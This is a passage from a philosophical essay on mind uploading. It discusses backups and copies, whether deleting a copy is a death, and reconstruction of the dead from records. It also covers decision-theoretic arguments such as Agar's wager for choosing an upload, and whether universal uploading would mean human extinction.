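The comparison with amnesia overstates how much of Ruth the backup preserves. A patient who forgets a year still has the brain she had during it, and events she can't recall may still affect her, for example by making her feel warmer towards her brother. Nothing Ruth did after January had any effect on the upload. When she is dying in December, none of her memories or intentions will pass from her to the upload, and the two are linked only through the woman she was in January. Defenders of branching identity would call them two continuations of that woman. They can tell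 Ruth in January that the backup gives her a second future, but it is less clear what they can tell her in December. Parfit thought a replica's survival was almost as good as one's own after an overlap of days and much less good after forty years, and Ruth's eleven months fall between the two.

### A backup every five minutes

For an optimist, more frequent backups would shrink the loss. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) imagines an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", and estimates that they could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If Ruth's last backup were five minutes old, an optimist would hardly count the accident as a misfortune, while a pessimist would think it just as bad as with an older backup.

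The newsletter Exolymph (2016) quotes Hanson as saying that "recently backed-up upload soldiers needn't fear death", and that their commanders would lose only bodies and brains, not experience and skills. Exolymph objects that going back to an earlier copy "is not the same as continuing to live". The soldier is already an upload, so this objection doesn't depend on the loss of neurons. Someone who believes that people can survive uploading could still share it if they think a person survives only when a later state develops from their latest one. Hanson's remark about commanders holds either way, because the army keeps the soldier's skills whether the restored copy is the same person or a new one.

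The blogger Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks he stops existing every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about these later people much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and carry on his projects and relationships. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. On this view, Ruth's loss is whatever the upload fails to carry on, including the peace with her brother, so a five-minute-old backup would lose almost nothing.

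Karnofsky suggests that anyone who finds this view horrifying should try believing it for a week, and he expects that they would soon feel normal. He may be right, but people also live comfortably with the ordinary view of survival, so comfort is no reason to prefer either. His view also makes backups attractive by lowering the standard for preserving someone. It implies that, strictly speaking, nobody survives an ordinary night, and so a backup preserves Ruth as well as the night does.

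### Is deleting a copy a death?

Most ems in Hanson's scenario are "spurs", copies that an em makes to do a short task and that stop or retire when it is done. Hanson writes for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that spurs last only a few hours and that ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, two hours of a spur's experience would take about seven seconds. According to Hanson, ems regard the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember", not as a death. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in the magazine Reason, explains the same word, "end", as "die".

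Whether the reviewer is right depends on the state of the copy. Deleting a file that nobody has ever run interrupts no experience, and while Ruth is alive, she loses only a backup. After December the same file is her last chance, and an optimist has as much reason to protect it as to protect a preserved brain. A paused copy that has already run may have memories that exist nowhere else. If somebody would otherwise have restarted it, deleting it is more like killing a patient under anaesthetic than throwing away a blank form.

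A running duplicate that has not diverged has no memories or plans of its own, so if someone stops it, everything in its mind continues in the other copy. Once the two have had different experiences, stopping one destroys something, and the loss grows with time. A copy that has spent an hour on a spreadsheet has little that the original lacks. After ten years it might be married, and few people would say that stopping it was merely a case of the original forgetting something.

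This makes Hanson's description plausible for short tasks, but it describes the loss from the original's side. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes it from the copy's side. You arrange for a temporary copy to help with a report, go to sleep, and wake up in a hotel room, where you learn on a video call that you are the copy. You protest that you wanted to make a copy, not to be one. The other you replies that tomorrow someone will wake up with your body, mind and friends, lacking only today's memories, and asks how that differs from an ordinary night's sleep.

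It differs in the same way as Ruth's case. The person who wakes up tomorrow will come from the other you, and nothing you thought today will have shaped them.

The copy, or spur, remembers agreeing to be ended, which gives it a better claim to have consented than most workers who accept harsh terms. But people can withdraw their consent to an operation until just before it starts. If the copy agreed at nine o'clock and wants to go on at six, its earlier agreement doesn't obviously settle the matter. The fact that Hanson's ems are at ease with ending doesn't help much either. His em economy quickly weeds out less productive ems, and an em that refused to end would be expensive to employ, so the surviving ems would be calm about ending whether or not it was death.

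In Karnofsky's story, the copy can also refuse to end. It can retire to a slow community of other retired copies, or stay at full speed as something like your twin, in which case neither of you may make a temporary copy again. Hanson thinks slow retirement is very cheap, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. But a retiree at human speed, at a thousandth of a typical worker's daily cost, also lives a thousandth as much each day, so a year of experience costs about the same at either speed. Slowing a copy down therefore mostly delays its experience, and Hanson himself says that the instability of em civilisation would limit how long a slow retiree could expect to last. He roughly extrapolates that the whole em era would last only a year or two of calendar time.

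Retiring a spur would also defeat the purpose of some jobs. Hanson suggests that police spurs could read private records and report only the crimes they found. Everyone else in the records would keep their privacy only if nobody could question the spur afterwards. A society that regarded ending a spur as death would have to give up this use of spurs or keep the retired ones isolated.

### One experience or two?

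Suppose two computers run Ruth's upload in identical virtual rooms, receiving the same inputs and going through the same states at the same time. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether this produces two streams of experience that feel exactly alike or only one stream. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication.

Bostrom argues that if Unification is true, identical brain states produce only one experience between them, so copying a brain in agony adds no agony to the world and is not objectionable on grounds of suffering. Torturing someone would also be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if a brain in exactly the resulting state existed somewhere else. Such a brain may well exist. Bostrom cites cosmological data suggesting that the universe is infinite, and in an infinite universe chance processes would almost certainly produce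 every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would already exist.

Unification may also make observations useless as evidence. We measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers will read 3.1 by mistake. Our reading is evidence only because, if the true value is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But if each exact experience can occur only once, however many brains have it, mistaken readings are as common as correct ones. Bostrom adds that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state new to the universe, and stop at 10:34.

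The only defender of Unification Bostrom found in print was Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argues that you never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end, so you must have been at both ends from the start. Bostrom answers that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, whether we say the brains changed places or stayed put and exchanged their matter.

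A defender of Unification could try to answer the arguments about pain and evidence by counting brains instead of experiences. Torture would be wrong because it puts one more brain in agony, and 2.7 would be the more likely reading because more brains observe it. But counting this way makes two brains in pain twice as bad as one, which is most of what Bostrom wanted. The arguments are persuasive about how we should act, but less so about what experience is.

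Bostrom deliberately leaves open how many persons there are. Duplication therefore implies that switching off one of Ruth's two computers reduces the amount of experience, but not that it kills anyone. The reduction is bad if she is enjoying herself and good if she has a headache. Someone who holds a psychological theory of identity can add that no one has died, since the other computer carries on everything in her mind. Someone who identifies a person with one particular process will say that one of two people has died, even though the two were mentally identical.

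If Duplication is true, running an upload on two machines in case one fails makes every headache happen twice. Bostrom's account of when one stream of experience becomes two suggests a way to avoid this. He imagines splitting a computer's copper wires lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. Before the insulation is added, current blocked in the upper half could flow through the lower half. Afterwards, the halves could respond independently to different inputs, and he thinks duplication happens at this point. On this account, engineers could double each small component to protect an upload from faults, and joining the outputs again before the next step would prevent a second stream.

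The split can also be incomplete. Bostrom considers leaky insulation that lets signals through at random, and computers whose components usually follow the program but sometimes don't. Such a computer could still complete a whole run correctly, partly by luck. He finds it implausible that a tiny change in reliability could switch the experience off completely, so he suggests that there can be a fraction of an experience, say 0.85 of one, which feels the same as a whole experience but is smaller in quantity. This offers another reply to Chalmers's fading argument, because Joe would notice nothing if his experience shrank in quantity without becoming dimmer.

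It is hard to know what 0.3 of a pain would be for the person who has it. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense as when one person suffers instead of two. But when one of two people stops suffering, that person is better off, whereas it isn't clear who benefits when the quantity of a single pain falls from 1 to 0.3 and it feels exactly as before.

### Rebuilding someone from records

Most people will die without leaving a scan or a preserved brain. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might still be able to reconstruct them from what they did leave. Human brains share roughly the same design, so even limited information about a person could help a lot in reconstructing them. Extensive video and detailed brain images might in principle be enough for something close to a functional duplicate. If someone rebuilt Einstein this way, an optimist could compare it to Einstein waking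 from a long coma, while a pessimist would say the process had at best created a copy of him.

Chalmers expects people to take the same side on reconstruction from records as they do on uploading from a scan. A closest-continuer theorist, for example, can count a reconstruction of Einstein as Einstein, since the original no longer exists. When the records are brain scans, reconstruction is uploading after a delay.

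Reconstructing Einstein from letters and films, however, raises an extra problem for an optimist. The reconstruction would have some memories because Einstein had them first and a letter described the event. The AI would fill the gaps with whatever a person of that sort would probably remember. Even if every guess were right, the guessed memories would match Einstein's only by luck, like those of Chalmers's imaginary twin. Psychological theorists who accept any cause of continuity still require a cause. A perfect reconstruction might therefore be partly a continuation of Einstein and partly a coincidence, and nobody could check which parts were which.

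Chalmers also wonders why our successors would rebuild any particular person out of the billions who have lived. A bank account earning compound interest might pay for it, if banks still exist by then. His own plan is to write about uploading, in the hope that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

### Chatbots of the dead and survey twins

Companies already sell much cruder imitations. *AI and the Afterlife* (Mladin, 2024), a report for the religious think tank Theos, describes several. Replika, now a companion chatbot with more than two million users, began as its founder's attempt to cope with a friend's death. Chinese funeral operators have reportedly charged about $7,268 for a digital likeness. In a South Korean documentary from 2020, a mother met a virtual version of her seven-year-old daughter, which asked her where she had been. Technologists had made it from photographs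 and memories with the help of a child actor.

HereAfter AI is more cautious. It interviews people while they are alive and lets relatives hear the recorded stories by asking questions. Its founder, James Vlahos, wants to restrict the system's answers to what the person provided, because invented answers "could be a horrible and deceptive experience for relatives". That makes it a talking archive, which most accurately describes what such records can support. Mladin objects to news reports of chatbots "with the personalities and memories of the deceased", because that wording presupposes that a collection of data can contain either.

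Researchers have measured how well a language model can imitate a living person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questionnaires as that person would. The participants answered the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the model matched people's answers 69 per cent of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The widely reported figure of 85 per cent is the first number divided by the second.

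Correcting for people's inconsistency is fair, but imitations that knew only a participant's demographic details scored 71 per cent on the same scale. Much of the success therefore came from knowing what similar people tend to say. The imitations did less well at predicting how participants would behave in economic games. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, a larger test in 2025, compared people with their imitations on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers.

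Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that anyone had survived. A wife might predict nearly all her husband's answers to a questionnaire without being her husband. Surveys offer only a few options per question, so very different people can give the same answers, and a two-hour interview leaves out almost everything a person remembers. The transcript runs to a few thousand words, while a human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. A well-preserved brain might still contain information the interviewer never collected, including whatever produced the person's answers and would have produced answers to questions nobody thought to ask. No one can yet read that information, and some of it may be missing.

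### Stored AI models

Similar questions now come up for AI systems, which people can copy, pause and store without solving any problem in neuroscience. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anthropic also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that the models' welfare matters. A stored set of weights is like Ruth's file in that it isn't running but someone could start it again.

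The same model weights serve many conversations at once, so it is unclear whom saving them would preserve. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers considers whether a user is talking to the model, to the hardware or to something that lasts only as long as the conversation. He favours an answer tied to the conversation, without claiming that current systems are conscious. If he is right, and if a conversation ever did involve a subject, keeping the weights would not be enough to preserve it. The company would also have to keep the record of the conversation, so deleting an old chat might do more to end a subject than retiring the model.

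## Is it rational to choose uploading when experts disagree?

Anyone offered a destructive scan would have to decide before philosophers agreed on whether people survive it. Refusing is also risky, because a dying patient might turn down a procedure that would have let them survive.

### How divided are philosophers?

In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the PhilPapers survey, which collects professional philosophers' views on standard questions. Of those who answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that it is death, and 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that it is survival. The 2009 survey had no question about uploading, but both surveys included one about teletransportation with new matter. The table also shows how the 2009 teletransportation answers, which Chalmers reports, varied with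 people's views of personal identity.

| Survey and respondents | Case | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, everyone | Teletransporter | 38% | 31% |
| 2009, psychological view | Teletransporter | 67% | 22% |
| 2009, biological view | Teletransporter | 12% | 70% |
| 2009, further-fact view | Teletransporter | 33% | 47% |
| 2020, everyone | Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| 2020, everyone | Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% |

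When the organisers compared similar departments and counted the answers in the same way, the share of philosophers who considered teletransportation survival stayed at about 36 per cent between the two surveys, while the share who considered it death rose only from 31.1 to 34.3 per cent. The overall totals show a larger shift against survival, but they are not directly comparable, because the 2020 survey covered a much broader group and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough.

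About 1,000 people answered the uploading question, and many had volunteered for extra questions. This probably made little difference, since people who received the question at random gave similar answers. A more serious problem is that the question didn't describe the procedure, so some respondents may have imagined a scan and others a gradual replacement, which many people think is safer.

People who thought a teletransporter preserved the traveller also tended to think that uploading was survival, but uploading had less support. One likely reason is that, for someone to survive uploading, the upload has to be conscious as well as the same person. In the 2020 survey, 39.2 per cent of respondents accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected this.

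### Practitioners and the public

People who work on brain preservation are much more optimistic. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers, clinicians, administrators and funders in the field. Respondents were asked whether the best possible emulation of them would revive them and continue their experience. Of the 22 who replied, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards yes, five at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure.

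The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that it probably favours optimists. They invited 46 people through their own professional networks and a conference on preservation. People who think an emulation would be somebody else have less reason to enter the field, and some who do enter it have money or a career at stake. Even people interested in being preserved are more divided than the 73 per cent suggests. In an earlier survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

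Studies of the public have mostly measured whether people find uploading morally acceptable. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 participants in total. In the pilot, 268 Americans read about a scientist who uploads himself by gradual replacement, using tiny machines that he injects. When the machines shut down, his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer.

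People who cared strongly about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn what the scientist did. Science fiction fans, people who feared death and people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve. According to a passage from the study quoted on LessWrong in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, the researchers had not expected the results about fear of death and condemnation of suicide. They also found that older people were more disapproving.

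Someone who condemns suicide can reasonably approve of the scientist if they believe he escapes death. But in the story he wakes up in the computer, so readers were judging an upload that had apparently worked. Their approval doesn't show that they would expect to survive a real upload.

Later work also links approval of uploading to personality and belief. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found the least approval among those who both believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports that manipulative people were more likely to approve. If uploading became popular, its popularity might therefore reflect users' temperament and growing familiarity with the idea more than evidence that it worked.

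### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people can decide about uploading without first settling the philosophical dispute. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) presents the choice as a bet on which of two thinkers is right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers and become vastly more intelligent, while John Searle argues that computers only manipulate symbols and cannot think.

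If you upload and Kurzweil is right, you gain a longer, healthier and more intelligent life. If Searle is right, you die and an unconscious machine takes your place. If you refuse to upload, you live whichever of them is right, and you can still have any enhancements that leave your biological brain intact. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right should refuse, because a 20 per cent chance of death is too high.

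Agar applies the same reasoning to gradual replacement. He expects people to accept chips for peripheral tasks such as processing visual information, but to stop before electronic circuits become the main basis of their minds.

He also suspects that most philosophers of mind would reject Searle's argument, but asks them to be modest enough to give its conclusion some weight. He may have underestimated its support. In Searle's best-known example, the Chinese room, someone who doesn't know Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67.1 per cent of those who answered said that there is no understanding in this case. Not all of them were philosophers of mind, and many presumably thought that some other machine could be conscious, since only 26.8 per cent rejected consciousness in future AI systems. Still, 20 per cent doubt is not unreasonable.

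Agar says the wager has only two possible results, since you either survive uploading or you don't. But even if Kurzweil is right about computers, a conscious upload might be somebody else. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that the upload would be conscious should therefore usually be less than 80 per cent confident of surviving.

### Is a chance of death enough?

In *Searle's wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that a rule against doing anything that might kill us would forbid too many ordinary actions, such as driving to work. He also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

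John Danaher, who describes the exchange for IEET, traces the first objection to a passage in Agar's 2010 book. In it, Agar says the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. He repeats the sentence in his 2011 article but adds that a tiny chance would not be enough.

Agar models his wager on Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, in which any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite loss. Uploading involves no infinite reward or loss, so the probability of each outcome matters, as Agar later conceded to Levy.

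Once we take the probabilities into account, a 20 per cent chance of death isn't enough by itself to make uploading irrational. If we count being dead as zero, an 80 per cent chance of life as an upload is better on average than a guaranteed biological life whenever the upload's life would be worth more than 1.25 times as much. Agar's argument therefore also depends on the biological life being very good.

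The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey thinks there is a good chance that people alive today will live for a thousand years by repairing their bodies. Agar expects people who are offered uploading to be healthy, with centuries ahead of them, so they would have far more to lose than we do. If de Grey is wrong and people go on ageing, many of those considering uploading will be old or ill, and Agar's wager will be a much weaker argument against it.

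### A healthy woman and her dying father

Suppose Nadia expects to live another 40 years and her father expects to live six months. A company offers each of them a destructive scan. Both think an upload would have a 0.7 chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 0.5 chance of being the same person as the original. By their estimates, each would have a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of surviving the scan.

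These numbers are invented. They assume that the scan works perfectly, that a year as an upload is as good as a biological year, and that an upload that is conscious but someone else is worth nothing to the person scanned. If B is the number of biological years given up and L is the number of years the upload would live, the scan is the better bet when

0.35 × L > B

Nadia should accept only if she expects the upload to live for more than 114 years, while her father should accept if he expects it to live for more than about 1.4. The table also shows the result for someone with a thousand years left, and for someone as confident of surviving as Agar's 80 per cent figure allows.

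| Biological life given up | Upload life needed if the chance of survival is 0.35 | Upload life needed if the chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 years | 7.5 months |
| 40 years | 114 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 years | 2,857 years | 1,250 years |

Agar accepts that the choice is different for someone about to die of cancer, who faces certain death from the disease and only a possible death from uploading. Gäb also thinks a terminally ill patient should probably accept. He calls uploading "a shot in the dark" but says such a patient has nothing to lose. This isn't quite true of Nadia's father, who would give up six months with his family, time that could be worth a great deal to him. If technicians started only after he had died naturally, he would give up no time, though his brain might be in worse condition by then.

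Nadia could also wait. If she lives for another 39 and a half years and then uploads, she will keep almost all of her biological life and still take the same gamble at the end. Waiting is risky only because she might become unable to upload, for example through sudden death or dementia. Suppose the probability of that is one in five. Uploading now would raise her chance of surviving as an upload by 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07, but she would give up about 39.5 years of biological life. The upload would have to live for more than 564 years to make that worthwhile. A harmless earlier scan would reduce the risk of waiting, if she thought a stored copy could preserve her.

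This gives a healthy person a stronger reason to refuse than Agar's wager does, because it doesn't require her to reject uploading forever. The reason doesn't apply to people who never age, since they would have no natural moment to switch. Chalmers says he would gladly choose gradual uploading over living on in a body that was slowing down.

### When a long enough life outweighs any doubt

Because an upload might live for a very long time, even a tiny chance of survival can look like a good bet. A 1 in 10,000 chance of living for a million years is worth 100 years on average. By the earlier reasoning, Nadia should give up her 40 years for it, even though she would almost certainly die. This is the same problem as in Pascal's argument, with a huge reward instead of an infinite one. Anyone selling uploads could answer a customer's doubts by promising a longer life.

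Nadia could avoid this result by giving later years less weight. Parfit's view gives her a reason to, since few psychological links might remain between her and an upload hundreds of thousands of years from now. She might also not want to live that long. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 44.9 per cent of those who answered would choose immortality and 41.3 per cent would not. If she discounts later years enough that even an endless life is worth no more than 100 ordinary years to her, an upload with a 0.35 chance of preserving her is worth at most 35 years, so she should keep her 40.

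She may not be able to judge what life as an upload would be worth, especially if uploading would make her far more intelligent. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* argues that radical enhancement can be a transformative experience, which you can't properly imagine beforehand and which changes what you care about. People considering the loss of a limb can learn from others who have lost one, but nobody can describe life with an IQ of 500. The first person to upload would also have no one to learn from. Later customers would have only the testimony of uploads, and it would still be disputed whether those uploads were the same people as the originals.

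### Can you bet on who you will be?

It is also unclear what a 0.5 chance of being the same person means. When surgeons say an operation has a 35 per cent survival rate, they mean about 350 of every 1,000 patients have survived it. Nadia's 0.35 instead comes from doubts about which theories of consciousness and identity are true. If 1,000 similar people had the same kind of scan, probably all or none of them would survive, and nobody could find out which by counting survivors.

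Doctors therefore couldn't learn the true rate from early patients. A government that encouraged a million people to upload would also be risking all their lives on a single bet. The expected number of survivors might look acceptable, but there would be a 65 per cent chance that everyone who uploaded died.

Surveys can't supply the missing number either. Among philosophers who chose either survival or death for uploading in 2020, about 34 per cent chose survival, which happens to be close to Nadia's 0.35. But that percentage only measures how many people found an idea convincing. If most of them relied on the same few arguments, a thousand votes might provide little more evidence than the arguments themselves.

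Some people think it is a mistake to ask whether you would survive. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's article *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one contributor says that asking for the probability that you will "really go on" is fundamentally confused. In the 2020 survey, 7.5 per cent of respondents thought there was no fact about whether someone would survive teletransportation. If they are right, there is no fact about Nadia's survival for her to bet on.

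She could still be unsure how much an upload should matter to her, and include that doubt in her decision. Suppose she thinks a conscious upload that isn't strictly her would give her half of what she wants from survival. The scan is then worth 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.525 times as much as a life of the same length, and she would need only about 76 years as an upload to match her 40.

This is a reasonable way to find out which of her beliefs affect the decision, but the answer is no more precise than her guesses. If she lowered her estimate of the chance of being the same person from 0.5 to 0.2, a figure just as hard to justify, the answer would rise to about 95 years.

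Her father's decision depends less on the numbers. Even if his chance of surviving were only 0.05, he would need just ten years as an upload to match his six months. He could be badly wrong about the metaphysics and still make a sensible choice, as long as nothing worse than death could happen to him.

### Dangers that remain if you survive

Uploading might have outcomes worse than death. An upload depends completely on whoever runs the computer, who could slow it down, alter its memories or surroundings, or switch it off. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger that whoever controls the system may not have the upload's interests at heart. They add that this should worry optimists more, because optimists believe the upload would be them.

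Unauthorised copying is another danger. In the same LessWrong discussion, the writer Gwern warns that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture it for what would feel like ages. A thief could also copy an upload to get free labour or learn its secrets. The original upload might not know, since copying a file leaves it unchanged. If branching preserves what matters, someone who chooses to upload should care about the stolen copies almost as much as about the one that stayed with the company. Switching off the company's copy or deleting its file would not help the others.

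Suffering could also happen by accident. An emulation with slight errors in the chemistry of mood or pain might be miserable. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical of brain emulations, a fault that technicians missed over a 48-hour weekend would last about five and a half years for the upload.

These risks change the decision for Nadia's father. Suppose that, if he survives, there is a one in four chance that his life as an upload would be as bad as the life he hopes for would be good, and just as long. The value of the bet falls from 0.35 to 0.35 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.175, so he would now need about 2.9 years as an upload for the scan to be worthwhile. If the chance of a bad life reached one half, no length of life would be enough, because a longer life would add as much expected suffering as happiness. A small chance of torture lasting a million years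 could outweigh everything else in the calculation, just as a small chance of a million happy years could. Even with only a week to live, he might reasonably refuse a scan from a company he didn't trust.

The law might not protect someone who chooses uploading. No uploads exist yet, so no court has had to decide what rights they have. After a destructive scan, a court might treat the person as dead, pass their savings to their heirs and treat the upload as the uploading company's property. If they survived as the upload, they might be unable to pay for the computer they ran on or to sue its owner. Optimists and pessimists about survival both have reason to want legal rights for conscious uploads, since an upload could suffer whether or not it was the original person.

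He could ask for a contract that limited his running speed, banned copying and let him stop the program whenever he wanted. The contract would be of little use if the company could alter the upload until it no longer wanted to stop. An independent trustee could inspect the system and shut it down if something went wrong, but would also have the power to kill him. Keeping a spare copy with the trustee would protect him if the company deleted his file, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal it from.

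## If everyone uploaded, would humanity be extinct?

Nadia and her father can each decide about uploading for themselves, because billions of other people will go on living in biological bodies whatever happens to the two of them. If everyone on Earth uploaded, nobody would still have a biological body. Whether humanity would then be extinct depends partly on whether anyone survives uploading and partly on what "humanity" means.

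### What the word can name

On the simplest definition, humanity is all living human beings, so it would end when the last member of *Homo sapiens* died. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that people who worry about humanity's survival mean only this. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People are still born, but they have no complex language, art or science. Many of us would say that humanity had ended although the species had not. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive, but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost.

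"Humanity" might instead mean a lineage, everyone joined by descent, whatever their species. It might also mean a community of persons who inherit one another's work and knowledge, or a set of values and practices such as science, morality and music. We have rarely needed to say which we meant because the species, the lineage, the community and the practices have so far existed together, but uploading could separate them.

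Finneron-Burns's own definition combines several of these. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if uploads replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. She includes bodies because, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she thinks it matters to us that our own species thinks and makes music, since we feel kinship with it, even if it doesn't matter to the universe which species does. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, replies that she still has to show why this kinship should matter so much.

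Including flourishing in Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity causes a separate problem. If a world government made everyone's life wretched, humanity would end by that definition, even with billions of people alive. If their great-grandchildren overthrew the government and flourished, humanity would, by the same definition, have come back from extinction. It is more natural to say that humanity had a terrible century, which suggests that humanity can lose and regain flourishing without ceasing to exist.

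### Terminal and final extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes two meanings of "human extinction" in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, whether or not it has successors, while final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. In an essay for Salon (2023), Torres counted at least six types of extinction that humanity could undergo.

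Torres uses the distinction to show that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may disagree completely. One wants our species to last, while the other would be content for it to die out as long as something suitable replaced it.

The idea of existential risk is closer to final extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced it, defining an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page quotes an explanation from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom later founded, that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species. A world of flourishing uploads would therefore not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

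Bostrom's definition doesn't require our successors to have any connection with us beyond coming from the same planet. If we died out and the descendants of raccoons built cities ten million years later, Earth-originating intelligent life would have continued, but hardly anyone would call that the survival of humanity. The definition is better suited to describing what he thinks is worth protecting than to deciding whether humanity still exists.

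Torres's definition also requires that the species disappear forever. Suppose everyone uploads but leaves human embryos in a freezer, and a thousand years later the uploads use artificial wombs to raise biological children. *Homo sapiens* would have had no members beyond the embryo stage for a millennium, but it would not have gone extinct forever. Nobody could have known on the day of the last scan whether terminal extinction had happened.

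### Species that end by changing

Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another. In an ordinary extinction, like the dodo's, the last members die without offspring. In pseudoextinction, every generation has children, and every child belongs to the same species as its parents, but over a very long time the population changes so much that biologists give its later members a new name. The old species then has no living members, though its descendants survive.

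If people evolved into a new species, that would count as terminal extinction but not final extinction. Sauchelli imagines descendants who develop new inherited traits because of environmental damage but still speak some of our languages and enjoy our books. He suspects that at least some scholars of existential risk would not call this our extinction. Finneron-Burns presumes the same, partly because she expects a later species to have greater abilities than ours. But evolution need not increase abilities, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, which she cites, people evolve to be numerous but unintelligent.

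Whether uploads could continue the human species depends on what makes something part of a species. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, not a class of similar things. Gold is a class, and any atom with 79 protons belongs to it, wherever the atom came from. They held that a species is a particular thing with a beginning and an end, and that organisms are its parts. An organism belongs to a species by descent, regardless of how closely it resembles the other members. A cub born to tigers would be a tiger even if it had no stripes, but a creature from a distant planet would not be one even if it matched a tiger gene for gene.

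The distinction between numerical and qualitative identity therefore applies to species as well as to coins and people. It may also mean that few cases count as pseudoextinction. If a population changes without splitting, it could be one individual throughout, just as a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are one animal. *Homo sapiens* would then have continued under a new name.

### Is an upload a descendant or a portrait?

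Descent doesn't always require shared material, so an upload could be made of something else and still possibly be a person's descendant. It may seem more like a portrait, which nobody considers the sitter's child, because technicians record a person and build a likeness from different material. But a retrovirus such as HIV copies its genes from RNA into DNA inside a cell, and the cell then makes the RNA for new viruses from that DNA. The new viruses can descend from the old one without containing any of its matter.

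More importantly, an upload, unlike a portrait, can produce others like itself. Each copy would inherit whatever the upload had learned since the scan and could pass on its own changes. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares an upload considering a copy to a parent considering a child. Both would think about the cost, the life the copy or child could expect, and how much they want someone like themselves around. He expects natural selection to act on uploads as it does on organisms. Uploads could therefore form a line of descent from human beings.

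Uploads would be an offshoot of *Homo sapiens*, not members of it, because they would not continue the same lineage in the sense that Ghiselin and Hull had in mind. A human grows from a single cell with genes from two parents. A scan records one brain, often after decades of life, and the emulation need not include a genome.

But biological descent alone is not enough for humanity to continue. Laboratories grow HeLa cells, which descend by cell division from a tumour in Henrietta Lacks, who died in 1951. If those cells outlived everyone, something with human ancestors would survive, but humanity would not. People who think of humanity as a lineage presumably mean a line of people who pass on languages, memories and skills along with genes. Conscious uploads would lack the genes but inherit almost everything else.

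### Could an AI be one of us?

A line of people connected partly by culture might also include artificial minds not scanned from a brain. Sauchelli asks what "us" means in warnings that AI may kill us all. He assumes that "us" and "humanity" refer to the same beings, and looks for an answer in theories of what each of us is.

On a biological view, each of us is a human organism, so neither an AI nor an upload could be one of us. On a psychological view, each of us is a mind. If functionalists are also right that a mind doesn't need living tissue, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and suitably connected memories and intentions might count as one of us. If such AIs outlived *Homo sapiens*, we would not be extinct.

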